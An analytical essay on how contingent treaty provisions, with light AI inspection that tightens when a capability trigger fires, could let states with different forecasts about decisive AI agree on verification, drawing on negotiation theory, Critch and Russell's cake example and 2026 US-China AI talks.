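# Contingent treaty provisions for states that disagree about whether AI will be decisive

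## The disagreement about decisive AI and why it blocks a verification deal

A contingent treaty provision is a term, fixed at signature, whose obligations depend on a later event. An AI treaty, for example, might require light inspection of the parties' data centres at first, and much stricter inspection if AI systems pass an agreed level of capability. The parties would not have to agree beforehand on whether AI will ever reach that level.

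Two states that disagree about whether AI will be decisive would find it hard to agree on verification. A state that expects the first country with advanced AI to gain lasting power over all others will want strict inspection, because it could lose its independence if another state cheated successfully even once. A state that expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, sees little reason to accept such intrusive inspection. Negotiation theorists argue that parties with different forecasts can often agree on terms that depend on what happens. No published work appears to apply that theory by name to AI verification, so the two states below, their numbers and the treaties they might sign are hypothetical, based on separate arguments about AI, arms control and bargaining.

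### Decisive advantage, takeoff and inspection

A decisive advantage is a lead in AI large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals and keep that position. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons met neither condition, since the United States could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union and the monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949. People who take the possibility seriously for AI usually have in mind systems that do AI research themselves, which widens the leader's lead, or systems so good at cyberattack and weapons design that a rival's existing forces no longer deter anyone.

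Takeoff usually means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The speed affects how much a given lead matters. If one country is six months ahead and takeoff lasts ten years, the follower is never far behind and can copy, buy or steal much of what it lacks. If takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes before the follower starts. But speed alone doesn't settle whether a lead is decisive. A leader could compound a small advantage over a decade, and a very fast takeoff might still leave the other side's nuclear submarines at sea and able to retaliate.

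State F and State S have the same arsenals, laboratories and chips, and differ only in their forecasts. F expects a fast takeoff and puts the chance that AI will be decisive at 50%, while S expects a slow takeoff and puts it at 5%. These are their priors, the probabilities they hold before seeing further evidence.

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. For AI, this might involve counting advanced chips, visiting data centres, examining the records of training runs (the long computations that produce a model) or testing the finished models. Stricter inspection is harder to evade, but it is also more expensive and intrusive.

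The greatest burden of verification is probably the loss of secrets. To confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model, an inspector has to learn a good deal about what it is doing instead, which may include valuable training methods, military work, or security weaknesses that an intelligence service could use later. Even talks can reveal secrets. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported the view of former American officials that AI safety talks offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, which presumably gives Beijing a reason to be careful. Inspection can also delay developers, who fall behind competitors outside the treaty if their training runs must wait for clearance or stop for a visit. Inspectors, tamper-resistant equipment and idle machines cost money as well, though this may be the easiest burden for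 governments that already treat AI as a strategic priority.

State S would pay all of this with certainty, against a danger to which it gives one chance in twenty.

### How much detection is enough

A simple model shows how far apart the two forecasts push the two states. Suppose a state that cheats gains G if nobody detects it and loses P if somebody does. Write d for the probability of detection, and count honest compliance as zero. The expected value of cheating is then

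(1 − d) × G − d × P.

Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which rearranges to

d ≥ G / (G + P).

The more a state could gain by cheating, the higher the probability of detection, d, must be to deter it. In arbitrary units, let P be 4, and let G be 100 if AI turns out to be decisive and 1 if it does not and the cheating state gains only a modest commercial or military edge. State F's expected gain is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5, so F needs d to be at least 50.5/54.5, or about 0.93. State S's expected gain is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95, so S needs d to be at least 5.95/9.95, or about 0.60.

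| Chance that AI is decisive | Expected gain from undetected cheating | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 5% (State S) | 5.95 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 0.84 |
| 50% (State F) | 50.5 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.96 |

The detection rate that a treaty needs is most sensitive to the chance of decisive AI when that chance is low. Going from no chance to 5% triples the required rate, while going from 50% to certainty hardly changes it. So S still needs inspection. It wants a working treaty but thinks a fairly loose one would work. Raising the detection rate from 0.60 to 0.93 is also harder than it looks, because the system must go from missing 40 violations in 100 to missing about 7, and the last ones found are likely to be the best hidden.

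Deterrence depends on what the potential cheat expects to gain, so the formula should in principle use the cheat's own forecast. If F knew for certain that S put the chance at 5%, F could accept 0.60, which is enough to deter a state with that belief. But F cannot inspect beliefs, and S has an incentive to understate the chance if doing so would lead to lighter inspection. S could also change its mind, most likely at the worst moment, when its own secret programme had begun to work. F therefore has good reason to plan as if S saw the prize as F does. S might concede that F is strongly tempted to cheat, but on S's forecast a successful cheat would most likely win F something worth 1, which S can tolerate.

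A compromise on the level of detection does not save the deal. At d = 0.75, F calculates that a cheat still expects to gain 9.6, so the treaty would not deter cheating, which is all F wants from it. S calculates that a cheat expects to lose 1.5, so S would be accepting more inspection than it thinks is needed. S might sign anyway if it valued the treaty enough, and the worked bargain below gives figures for this. The alternative is to keep detection at 0.60 and raise the penalty, but satisfying F would mean raising it from 4 to about 34. A threat that large is hard to make credible, especially if the offender may by then be too strong to punish.

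Among other simplifications, the model treats detection as all or nothing and assumes it comes early enough to deny the cheating state its prize. It also assumes governments weigh a small chance of catastrophe by its expected value, when many would weigh it more heavily. Giving it more weight would raise both thresholds, but some gap between F and S would remain as long as they disagreed about the size of the prize.

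### What makes a provision contingent

A treaty that began with light inspection and tightened later could in principle serve both states, provided that the tightening was part of the deal from the start. The treaty text has to contain the trigger, meaning the observable event that switches the provision on or off, and the obligations that follow. An example would be a clause under which inspectors may enter every large data centre within thirty days of any party's training a model that exceeds a stated score on a stated test. (Whether anyone can devise a test that both sides would trust is a dispute of its own.)

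A withdrawal clause also responds to events, but only by letting a party leave. If F's fears came true, F could use the clause only to end the inspections when it most wanted them tightened. An expiry date takes effect on the same day however much AI has advanced. A promise to renegotiate requires the parties to meet but leaves the result open, and by then one of them may hold a lead and have the least reason to give anything up. With a contingent provision, the parties agree on the terms at signature, while each is still unsure who will be ahead.

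### What Washington and Beijing have said

The public record does not support treating the United States as F and China as S, or the reverse. Neither government seems to have published even a rough probability that AI will prove decisive, and most of what their leaders have said about AI is consistent with both forecasts.

American terminology is especially easy to misread. President Donald Trump's administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI. When the United States and China announced a dialogue in September 2026, the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council called it an AI Dialogue; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese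 wording gives no sign of it. Because SI is only a new name for AI, its use in official documents is not evidence that anyone in Washington expects machines far beyond human ability, let alone soon.

Trump's own remarks are mostly about regulation and rivalry. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November he called AI "almost completely good", conceded that it had "some bad elements", and said that the United States opposed any robust regulation of it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president might say these things because he thought the first country to build very powerful AI would dominate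 the rest, or because he thought of AI as a large and profitable industry. The example also makes F and S equally strong, whereas a real government that believes it is ahead may dislike inspection whatever it expects from takeoff.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the diplomacy, has taken a somewhat different line. In a speech on 10 November he said that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advances. A contingent provision rests on a similar intuition but adds a trigger and an obligation. Ten days later he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks. That argument concerns present harm and reveals little about his view of takeoff. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries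 those remarks, also reports that he played down earlier differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over restrictions on AI chips. Critics of China in Congress are pressing for tighter export controls, Business Standard reports. None of these disputes is openly about takeoff speeds, but they show that American officials and legislators who can each slow or stop a treaty disagree about how to handle Chinese AI.

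President Xi Jinping's statements are the most authoritative on the Chinese side. At the White House in September, he said that the two countries might compete over AI but could cooperate even more, and that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He called for joint work against misuse and for keeping AI under human control. His call for human control suggests some concern about what advanced systems might do, but a government can fear accidents and misuse without expecting any country to win a decisive lead. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the leaders' positions in Shenzhen as contrasting approaches to governance. They do contrast, but this does not show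 that the leaders have different forecasts about AI.

Open disagreement is harder to find in China, where officials keep close to the leader's wording, but emphasis varies. The commerce ministry has treated AI as an item in trade consultations. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, writes with more urgency. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she pointed to the extraordinary pace of development and a growing number of incidents with frontier systems, and found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks. She is a scholar, and her views do not commit the government.

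The United States and China also had different purposes in the previous round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because China seemed to treat the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States treated it as a specialised channel for managing security risks. If that is right, the two delegations could have held identical forecasts about AI and still wanted different things from the meeting.

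### Where the talks stand

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI, as a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), ABC News judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought the working-level arrangements were worth having.

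The incident channel is the closest these announcements come to a contingent provision, since an incident would presumably lead one government to alert the other. But Berkowitz noted that nobody had specified which incidents would count or what notice each side would give. Without those details, the channel has no trigger or obligation that anyone could check. Bessent said in his November speech that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. These exchanges could help prepare for verification, because inspectors need tests that both governments understand, but they give no one a right to inspect.

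The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no military pledge. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The first commitment is much broader than the second, since many military decisions are not major actions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, which may be a loose description of the same understanding. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of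 military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

None of these announcements limits what either country may build or grants a right to inspect it, and no later announcement had done so as of early December 2026. The two countries also remain in dispute over chips. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

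## Why different forecasts can make agreement easier

Since at least 1982, when Howard Raiffa published *The Art and Science of Negotiation*, negotiation theorists have argued that a disagreement about the future can help two parties reach a deal. If they expect different futures, they can write a contract that gives each side most of its benefits in the future it thinks likely. Each then expects to do well without having to persuade the other. Moffitt (2004), in *Contingent Agreements*, calls this agreeing to disagree about the future.

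### Trading on a disagreement

Lax and Sebenius, two American scholars of negotiation, argue in an essay adapted from their 2006 book *3-D Negotiation* that many overlooked gains come from differences between the parties. Negotiators usually look for common ground instead. When Egypt and Israel negotiated over Sinai, their positions on the boundary were incompatible. But Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, so they settled on a demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag. Parties can also trade on differences in patience, tolerance for risk, or what they expect to happen. Sebenius had earlier written about the Law of the Sea talks, where governments tied payments for seabed mining to the mines' later profits.

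Their example of different forecasts is the sale of a company. The owner expects fast growth and the buyer doubts it, so they cannot agree on a fixed price. They can agree instead on a payment now and a later payment, called an earn-out, that depends on the company's results. Suppose the owner will not take less than $14 million and the buyer will not pay more than $10 million. The buyer offers $6 million now and another $12 million if the company meets a profit target. The owner thinks the company has a 75% chance of meeting the target, so she values the offer at 6 + 0.75 × 12 = $15 million. The buyer thinks the chance is 25% and expects to pay 6 + 0.25 × 12 = $9 million. Although their limits are $4 million apart, each expects to do $1 million better than their own limit.

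The apparent gains can be very large. In *Jessie Jumpshot*, a teaching case from MIT OpenCourseWare, an athlete gives her prospective team a 60% chance of winning the title, while the team's management gives it 10%. She therefore values each dollar of title bonus at 60 cents, while the team expects it to cost 10 cents. She has another offer worth $2.1 million, and the team will pay up to $3 million. A plain salary of $2.5 million puts her a little under $0.4 million ahead of her other offer and the team $0.5 million under its limit. With no salary and a $10 million title bonus, she expects to be $3.9 million ahead and the team expects to be $2 million under.

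But one side will regret that contract. If the team does not win, the athlete will have played for nothing after turning down $2.1 million, and if it does win, it will owe her $10 million. Her agent will push for salary even though she and the team would both prefer the bonus, because he earns commission only on salary. A ministry or company burdened by inspections might likewise work against a treaty that suited its government.

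The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* summarises a procedure that Lawrence Susskind of MIT recommends. Each party describes the future it expects, they negotiate what they will do in each of those futures, and they put both sets of terms in the contract. State F and State S would write one set of inspection rules to apply if AI advances rapidly and another to apply if it spreads gradually.

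A contingent offer can also test whether a party believes its own forecast. A builder who promises to finish in two months should be willing to accept a penalty for lateness in return for a bonus for punctuality, if the promise is honest. Suppose strict inspection after a trigger would cost S 20 in some arbitrary unit. If S really gives the trigger a 5% chance, promising it costs S only 1 in expectation, but if S privately believes 50%, the promise costs 10. So a refusal should make F suspicious. It would not prove that S was lying, since S might have a secret that it would not risk exposing at any odds. Still, even a rough test would be useful to F. (Acceptance can be worrying too, because a rival's willingness to bet may mean that it knows something.)

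### What the contract needs

These arrangements depend on conditions that are fairly easy to meet when building a house and much harder to meet in an arms treaty.

The parties must be able to tell whether the event has happened. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, a study of contracts between automated negotiators, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) agree with the theorists that contingent terms can make a deal possible when no unconditional contract would satisfy both sides. But sometimes only one party can observe the event, and it may lie if the truth would harm its interests. They conclude that the contract needs a way to verify the event that neither party can manipulate and that is not too expensive. This is difficult for AI because the state whose laboratory first passes a capability threshold would be the first to know, and would then have to admit the inspectors. De Clippel,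 Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, analyse bargaining in which private information has become public or verifiable by the time the parties carry out their agreement. F and S would have to set up the arrangements that make the information public or verifiable.

It also matters who can influence the event. After the sale of a company, the buyer usually runs it, and could move sales to another subsidiary to hold down the profit that determines the earn-out. A seller who stays on as manager could inflate the profit by cutting research. The two sides can then quarrel over whether the company missed its target because of a poor market or deliberate manipulation. This is presumably why Lax and Sebenius say that an earn-out needs adequate incentives and monitoring. If a high test score would bring in inspectors, a government would be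 similarly tempted to tell its laboratories to score badly or to leave their best system untested.

Sandholm and Lesser raise the further difficulty that nobody can list all the events that might matter. Even ten events that either happen or don't can combine in 1,024 ways, and a complete contract might need different terms for each. Treaty drafters would have to choose a few triggers and accept that AI might become dangerous without setting off any of them.

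Their own solution is to let either party leave at any time by paying a penalty fixed in advance. Each party can then respond to what it learns, and nobody has to define or verify an event. They prove that such contracts can raise both parties' expected payoffs and allow deals that would be impossible if neither could leave. This might suit two firms, but for F it has the same flaw as a withdrawal clause, which can end inspections but cannot tighten them.

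The parties also need roughly equal access to information about the event. Guhan Subramanian, a Harvard professor of law and business quoted by the Harvard Program on Negotiation, warns that a homeowner who doubts a builder's schedule may be misinformed and will then overpay through the bonus. The builder knows how many workers he has, and a state with a large secret AI programme would have a similar advantage in betting on how fast AI will progress.

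Finally, contingent commitments need some way to make the losing party comply. Susskind calls them self-enforcing because the parties need not meet again when a surprise occurs. That removes one occasion for delay, but a customer can also sue a builder who breaks a contract, and states have no comparable court. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025) models partners who are free to leave an agreement that favours one of them. They learn which one only as disputes arise, and each leaves once sufficiently convinced that it is the unlucky one. In this model, some worthwhile agreements never begin, and those that do are certain to end. Uncertainty about who benefits keeps the partners in the agreement, and an AI treaty loses much of that uncertainty when its trigger fires.

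### Alice, Bob and the cake

The most precise version of the argument comes from computer science. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask how an agent should act for two parties who want different things and make different forecasts. The agent can be anything that follows a policy, such as a robot or a corporation. They write that their result has implications for treaties.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

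If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob then each expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Both prefer this bet to the even split, although one of them will end up with nothing.

The bet works only because they disagree strongly. The second half of a cake is worth less than the first, so with these values a party must be more than two-thirds sure of its colour to prefer the bet. If each were only 60% sure, each would expect 18 from the bet and would do better to share.

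A robot that gave Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights could not carry out this policy. The economist John Harsanyi proved that when people share forecasts, an agent can serve them efficiently by maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell show that this fails when their forecasts differ. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot splits every cake. If it is higher, Alice gets every cake, whatever its colour, and if it is lower, Bob does. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, splitting the cake scores the same as giving it all to the person with the higher weight, but no way of choosing between these options gives both people an expected 27.

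Their main theorem describes all Pareto-optimal policies, which are those where no party could do better without another doing worse. Under such a policy, the agent must shift weight towards the party whose forecasts prove better.

The proof starts from the fact that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of what each party expects to get, by its own forecasts. Critch and Russell then treat those weights as probabilities, as if a hidden coin toss had decided whether the world works as Alice believes or as Bob believes. An agent that saw a red cake would infer, by Bayes' rule, that it was probably in Alice's world, and would give more weight to her interests. The best policy for this imaginary agent is also Pareto-optimal for the real Alice and Bob. The coin toss is only a calculating device, so the agent doesn't need its own view about who is right.

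For two parties, the result is a short formula. Let w be the first party's starting weight, and let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second parties gave to what has since happened. The first party's new weight is

w × p / (w × p + (1 − w) × q).

When the parties made the same forecast, p equals q, the weights stay where they were, and Harsanyi's rule returns as a special case.

### The formula applied to F and S

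Critch and Russell were thinking of nations that might share one AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, starts from the same case. Neither paper discusses inspection, but F and S also want terms that serve them both in futures to which they give different odds, so the formula can be tried on their case.

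Suppose F gives the trigger a 50% chance of firing, S gives it 5%, and the two start with equal weights. If the trigger fires, F's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 0.91. If it does not fire, F's weight falls to 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 0.34. The rules that apply after the trigger fires should therefore be close to what F would choose, and the rules that apply if it does not fire should lean towards what S would choose while still taking F's preferences into account. Firing shifts the weights more because S thought it very unlikely, while F gave the trigger an even chance of not firing.

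The starting weights, which the theorem does not determine, would depend on how badly each state needed the treaty and what alternatives it had.

| F's starting weight | F's weight if the trigger fires | F's weight if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

Even a weak F would hold most of the weight after the trigger fired. The weights would also shift gradually if it did not fire. If each state thought the yearly chance of the trigger firing would stay constant over a ten-year treaty, F's weight would fall from 0.50 at signature to 0.42 after five years without a trigger and 0.34 after ten. This suggests that the inspection rules should relax gradually as long as the trigger does not fire, which a treaty whose terms change only when it fires would not allow.

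With equal starting weights, each state expects its own weight to average about 0.63. But the forecasts of F and S differ less sharply than those of Alice and Bob, and their gains are smaller. Suppose F and S were dividing the same cake, with the trigger in place of the colour. If F took the whole cake when the trigger fired and S took it otherwise, F would expect 15 and S would expect 28.5. F would prefer an even split, which gives each state 20. Both would prefer a milder bet in which F takes the whole cake if the trigger fires, and if it does not, S has a 30% chance of taking the whole cake and they otherwise share it equally. F then expects 22 and S expects 21.85.

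The theorem requires each party to know what the other believes and not to change its own beliefs in response. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. Two governments are unlikely to meet it, since each has reason to misstate its forecast. If the treaty set its weights by the formula and accepted S's stated forecast, S could raise its expected weight from 0.627 to 0.633 by claiming that the trigger was impossible. The gain is tiny, and S would have no weight if the trigger occurred, but a state that expected to escape its obligations anyway might accept that. Negotiators would do better to bargain over concrete terms than to ask for probabilities.

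Critch and Russell also require that the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after they learn who has won the bet. This hardly matters in the cake example, because a robot cuts the cake, but an inspection treaty has no robot to carry it out. If the trigger fired, S would have to open its own data centres when it had most to lose by doing so. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case in which the parties keep some control over the agent that serves them.

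The gains may not be real, however. Alice and Bob both expect 27, but they cannot both be right about the cake. Under any single forecast, the bet is worth 30 to them combined, while sharing is worth 40. They like the bet because each is confident that the other will lose. This is a serious objection to betting on something irrelevant, such as the colour of a cake. It has less force against contingent inspection, because the value of inspection depends on how AI develops. If AI is about to become decisive, strict inspection may prevent a catastrophe, and if AI is developing slowly, much of the burden is unnecessary. Different forecasts make the bargain easier to strike, but two states with identical forecasts could still want inspection to depend on the evidence.

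### Evidence from practice

Negotiators often miss contingent deals that would help them. Kray, Lind and Thompson (2005), in *It's a Bet!*, suspected that people build on a difference in forecasts only if they treat the negotiation as a problem to solve together, and that this depends on balancing concern for the relationship with the other side against the need to answer to somebody for the result. They varied both concerns in two experiments. In the first, participants negotiated with room for joint gains, and the experimenters recorded whether they made a contingent agreement and how much they gained together. The second used a written scenario to replicate and extend the findings. Both experiments supported the hypothesis that negotiators are less likely to solve problems and make contingent agreements when the two concerns are out of balance.

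That is discouraging for arms control, if it carries over. A diplomat who must answer to a suspicious legislature and has no relationship with the other delegation would seem to have the wrong combination. But the participants were individuals in a study, and governments have lawyers and months to notice an option that a participant might overlook. The experiments also concern whether people make such agreements, which is the easier half of the problem.

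American courts provide better evidence that people use outcome-dependent terms. *Contracting on Litigation* (Spier and Prescott, 2019) describes opponents in a lawsuit who agree before trial to adjust whatever the jury awards. In a "high-low" agreement, the defendant guarantees the plaintiff a minimum and the plaintiff accepts a maximum. Because of one such agreement, the defendant in a medical malpractice case paid $5.3 million after the jury awarded $30 million. In another case, the parties agreed on $6,000, $11,250 or $22,500, depending on how much of the fault the jury assigned to the defendant. Among more than 2,700 cases in New York State's summary jury trial programme, which holds shortened trials, about 80% had high-low agreements.

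Spier and Prescott also reach a result much like the cake theorem, using a model of litigation unrelated to AI. In their model, the best contract for two litigants who dislike risk and disagree about the verdict is a fixed sum plus a payment that depends on the outcome. That payment rises with the ratio of the probabilities the two sides assigned to the outcome, the same ratio that shifts the weights in Critch and Russell's formula.

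The 80% figure is less encouraging for F and S than it looks. A high-low agreement narrows the range of possible payments, so it works mainly as insurance, whereas a bet on different forecasts widens the range. Data from a large insurer fit this explanation, since contested claims with above-median risk were four to five times as likely to have high-low agreements as those with below-median risk. Several state-sponsored programmes also use these agreements, which may have made them routine. A court can also enforce every one of them. The malpractice plaintiff had to accept $5.3 million after a jury awarded $30 million, and could hardly have obtained the rest by refusing to comply.

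The litigation research also suggests that different forecasts may come partly from self-interest. When experimenters randomly assigned people to play plaintiff or defendant, each side judged the case in its own favour, and settlement talks broke down more often when those judgments were more self-serving. Experienced lawyers were as overconfident as novices. If F's and S's forecasts are biased in this way, a contingent treaty still lets them sign without first correcting the bias, but the more overconfident state will get a worse surprise. Optimism need not prevent a deal, however. The economist Muhamet Yildiz found that bargainers who are each too optimistic about their future bargaining power must agree at once if their optimism is strong and lasts long enough. So F and S could sign now while each still hoped for a stronger position later.

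Spier and Prescott find that contingent terms reduce the number of full settlements, because litigants who can share the risks of a trial, or bet on its result, have less reason to avoid one. Similarly, a clause about what happens if AI advances rapidly could give two governments a respectable reason to postpone a broader agreement that both would have accepted, especially if one of them privately expected the clause never to apply.

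## Light inspection that tightens on a trigger: a worked bargain

A small cost model shows how a contingent treaty could suit both State F and State S when neither of two simpler treaties would. The figures are invented, not estimated. They are all costs, so each state wants the lowest total.

Each state loses 1 under light inspection. Under strict inspection it loses 10, mostly in secrets. Assume for now that nobody can evade strict inspection. If AI proves decisive while only light inspection is in place, each state expects to lose 100, since its rival may have cheated and won. Without a treaty, each state spends 5 on the race whatever happens and expects to lose another 60 if AI proves decisive. The 60 is less than 100 because a state without a treaty keeps racing and may stay level, while a state that relies on a weak treaty holds back and may learn too late that its rival did not.

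| Regime | Cost if AI is decisive | Cost if it is not | F expects | S expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 65 | 5 | 35 | 8 |
| Always light | 101 | 1 | 51 | 6 |
| Always strict | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

S would sign the light treaty, but F thinks it is worse than no treaty. F would sign the strict one, which saves it 25, but S would be 2 worse off than with no treaty, so they sign neither.

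With these costs, any state that puts the chance of decisive AI above 10% rejects light inspection, and any state that puts it below about 8% rejects strict inspection. Two states with forecasts of 12% and 7% would therefore deadlock, just as they would with forecasts of 50% and 5%.

### Adding the trigger

A light-first treaty begins with light inspection and moves to strict inspection when a trigger fires. The trigger may fail to fire in time, or it may fire when AI is not going to be decisive. Let r, the timely-warning rate, be the share of decisive cases in which the trigger fires early enough for strict inspection to be in place first. Let false alarms occur in 5% of non-decisive cases. A state that gives decisive AI a probability p then expects to pay

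p × [10r + 101(1 − r)] + (1 − p) × [0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1].

This comes to 51.2 − 45.5r for F and 6.4 − 4.55r for S. If r is 0.9, the expected loss is about 10.3 for F and 2.3 for S. Both do far better than with no treaty, so both sign. F loses slightly more than it would under permanent strict inspection, but S would not have accepted those terms.

F refuses if r is below about 0.36. S signs whatever r is, because even with a useless trigger it loses 6.4 under the treaty instead of 8. S still has a reason to want a good trigger, because a 5% chance of losing 100 is worth insuring against. It prefers light-first to permanent light inspection once r passes about 0.09.

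Even if F were certain that AI would be decisive, it would still sign as long as r was at least 0.40. Above that figure, a state would rather sign than not, whatever its forecast. The two governments could therefore argue about the quality of the trigger without first settling whether AI will be decisive.

That argument might be just as hard, though. A government that expects takeoff to last a few weeks will probably also expect little warning, so F's forecast can lead it to estimate r low, and the parties would again be negotiating over that forecast. Evidence on how much warning AI developers and governments would get is a separate matter.

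If S trusted the trigger, then with r at 0.9 and false alarms at 5%, a firing would raise S's probability of decisive AI from 5% to about 49% by Bayes' rule. S would then expect to lose 34 without a treaty and 10 under strict inspection, so it would want strict inspection for its own protection. The exception is a state whose own laboratory set off the trigger, since it may now expect to win.

### Allowing for broken promises

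The compliance rate, h, is the probability that both states carry out the stricter terms once the trigger fires. Strict inspection starts in time only if the warning comes and both states comply, so r × h replaces r in the formulas. F's expected cost becomes 51.2 − 45.5rh, compared with 35 without a treaty.

| | h = 1 | h = 0.8 | h = 0.6 | h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 10.3 | 18.5 | 26.7 | 34.8 |
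| r = 0.7 | 19.4 | 25.7 | 32.1 | 38.5 (refuses) |
| r = 0.5 | 28.5 | 33.0 | 37.6 (refuses) | 42.1 (refuses) |
| r = 0.3 | 37.6 (refuses) | 40.3 (refuses) | 43.0 (refuses) | 45.8 (refuses) |

F would sign with excellent warnings even if it expected the states to break their word more often than not, but with mediocre warnings it would need to trust them considerably. The past record of such promises is a better guide to h than any figure in the table.

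This treatment of h is crude because it counts the full loss from false alarms even when the states ignore them, which overstates the totals by at most 0.2 for F and 0.4 for S. Assuming that the states either both comply or both refuse is a worse simplification, because F might lose more than 100 if it opened its data centres and S kept its own shut.

### Other inputs, other bargains

The example would prove little if it worked only with one set of numbers, so the next table changes one input at a time and gives the lowest value of r × h at which each state signs.

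| Change to the example | F signs from | S signs from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0 |
| Light inspection costs 3, not 1 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| False alarms in 50% of non-decisive cases | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Strict inspection fails one time in five | 0.46 | 0 |
| Without a treaty, decisive AI costs 90, not 60 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Without a treaty, decisive AI costs 30, not 60 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Under light inspection, decisive AI costs 200, not 100 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

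F's answer depends most on the last three rows. F fears that a weak treaty will lull it into holding back, so its main comparison is between being caught by surprise inside a treaty and having no treaty. A government confident of winning an open race would expect to lose little from having no treaty, so it would demand very good warnings.

False alarms matter mainly to S, so the two states would disagree about how sensitive to make the trigger. If the false-alarm rate rises by ten percentage points, F loses 0.45 and S loses 0.86. F would accept that increase in exchange for an improvement of one percentage point in r, while S would want about 19.

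A middle level of inspection could also break the deadlock. Suppose it cost 5 and cut the loss from decisive AI from 100 to 50. The total expected cost would be 30 for F and 7.5 for S, and both would sign. The detection model ruled out this compromise because F insisted on full deterrence, whereas here F accepts anything better than no treaty. Light-first at r = 0.9 has a much lower expected cost for both, but F prefers the middle option if r is below about 0.47.

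F could also pay S to accept strict inspection from the start, perhaps with trade concessions. If the alternative were no treaty, S would need compensation of only 2, and F would save 25. If light-first were also an option, S would ask for more, but the states could compare the total cost of the two treaties and divide the savings. Permanent strict inspection costs the two states 20 in total. Light-first costs them 57.7 − 50.05r, which is lower only when r is above about 0.75. With poorer warnings, F does better to buy strict inspection from the start, provided that S will sell access to its secrets at a price F's legislature can be persuaded to pay, which may be a hard condition to meet.

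### If-then commitments

AI companies have tried something similar. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A developer promises to delay any model that has a certain dangerous capability unless certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky's follow-up paper (2024) discusses which capabilities should count.

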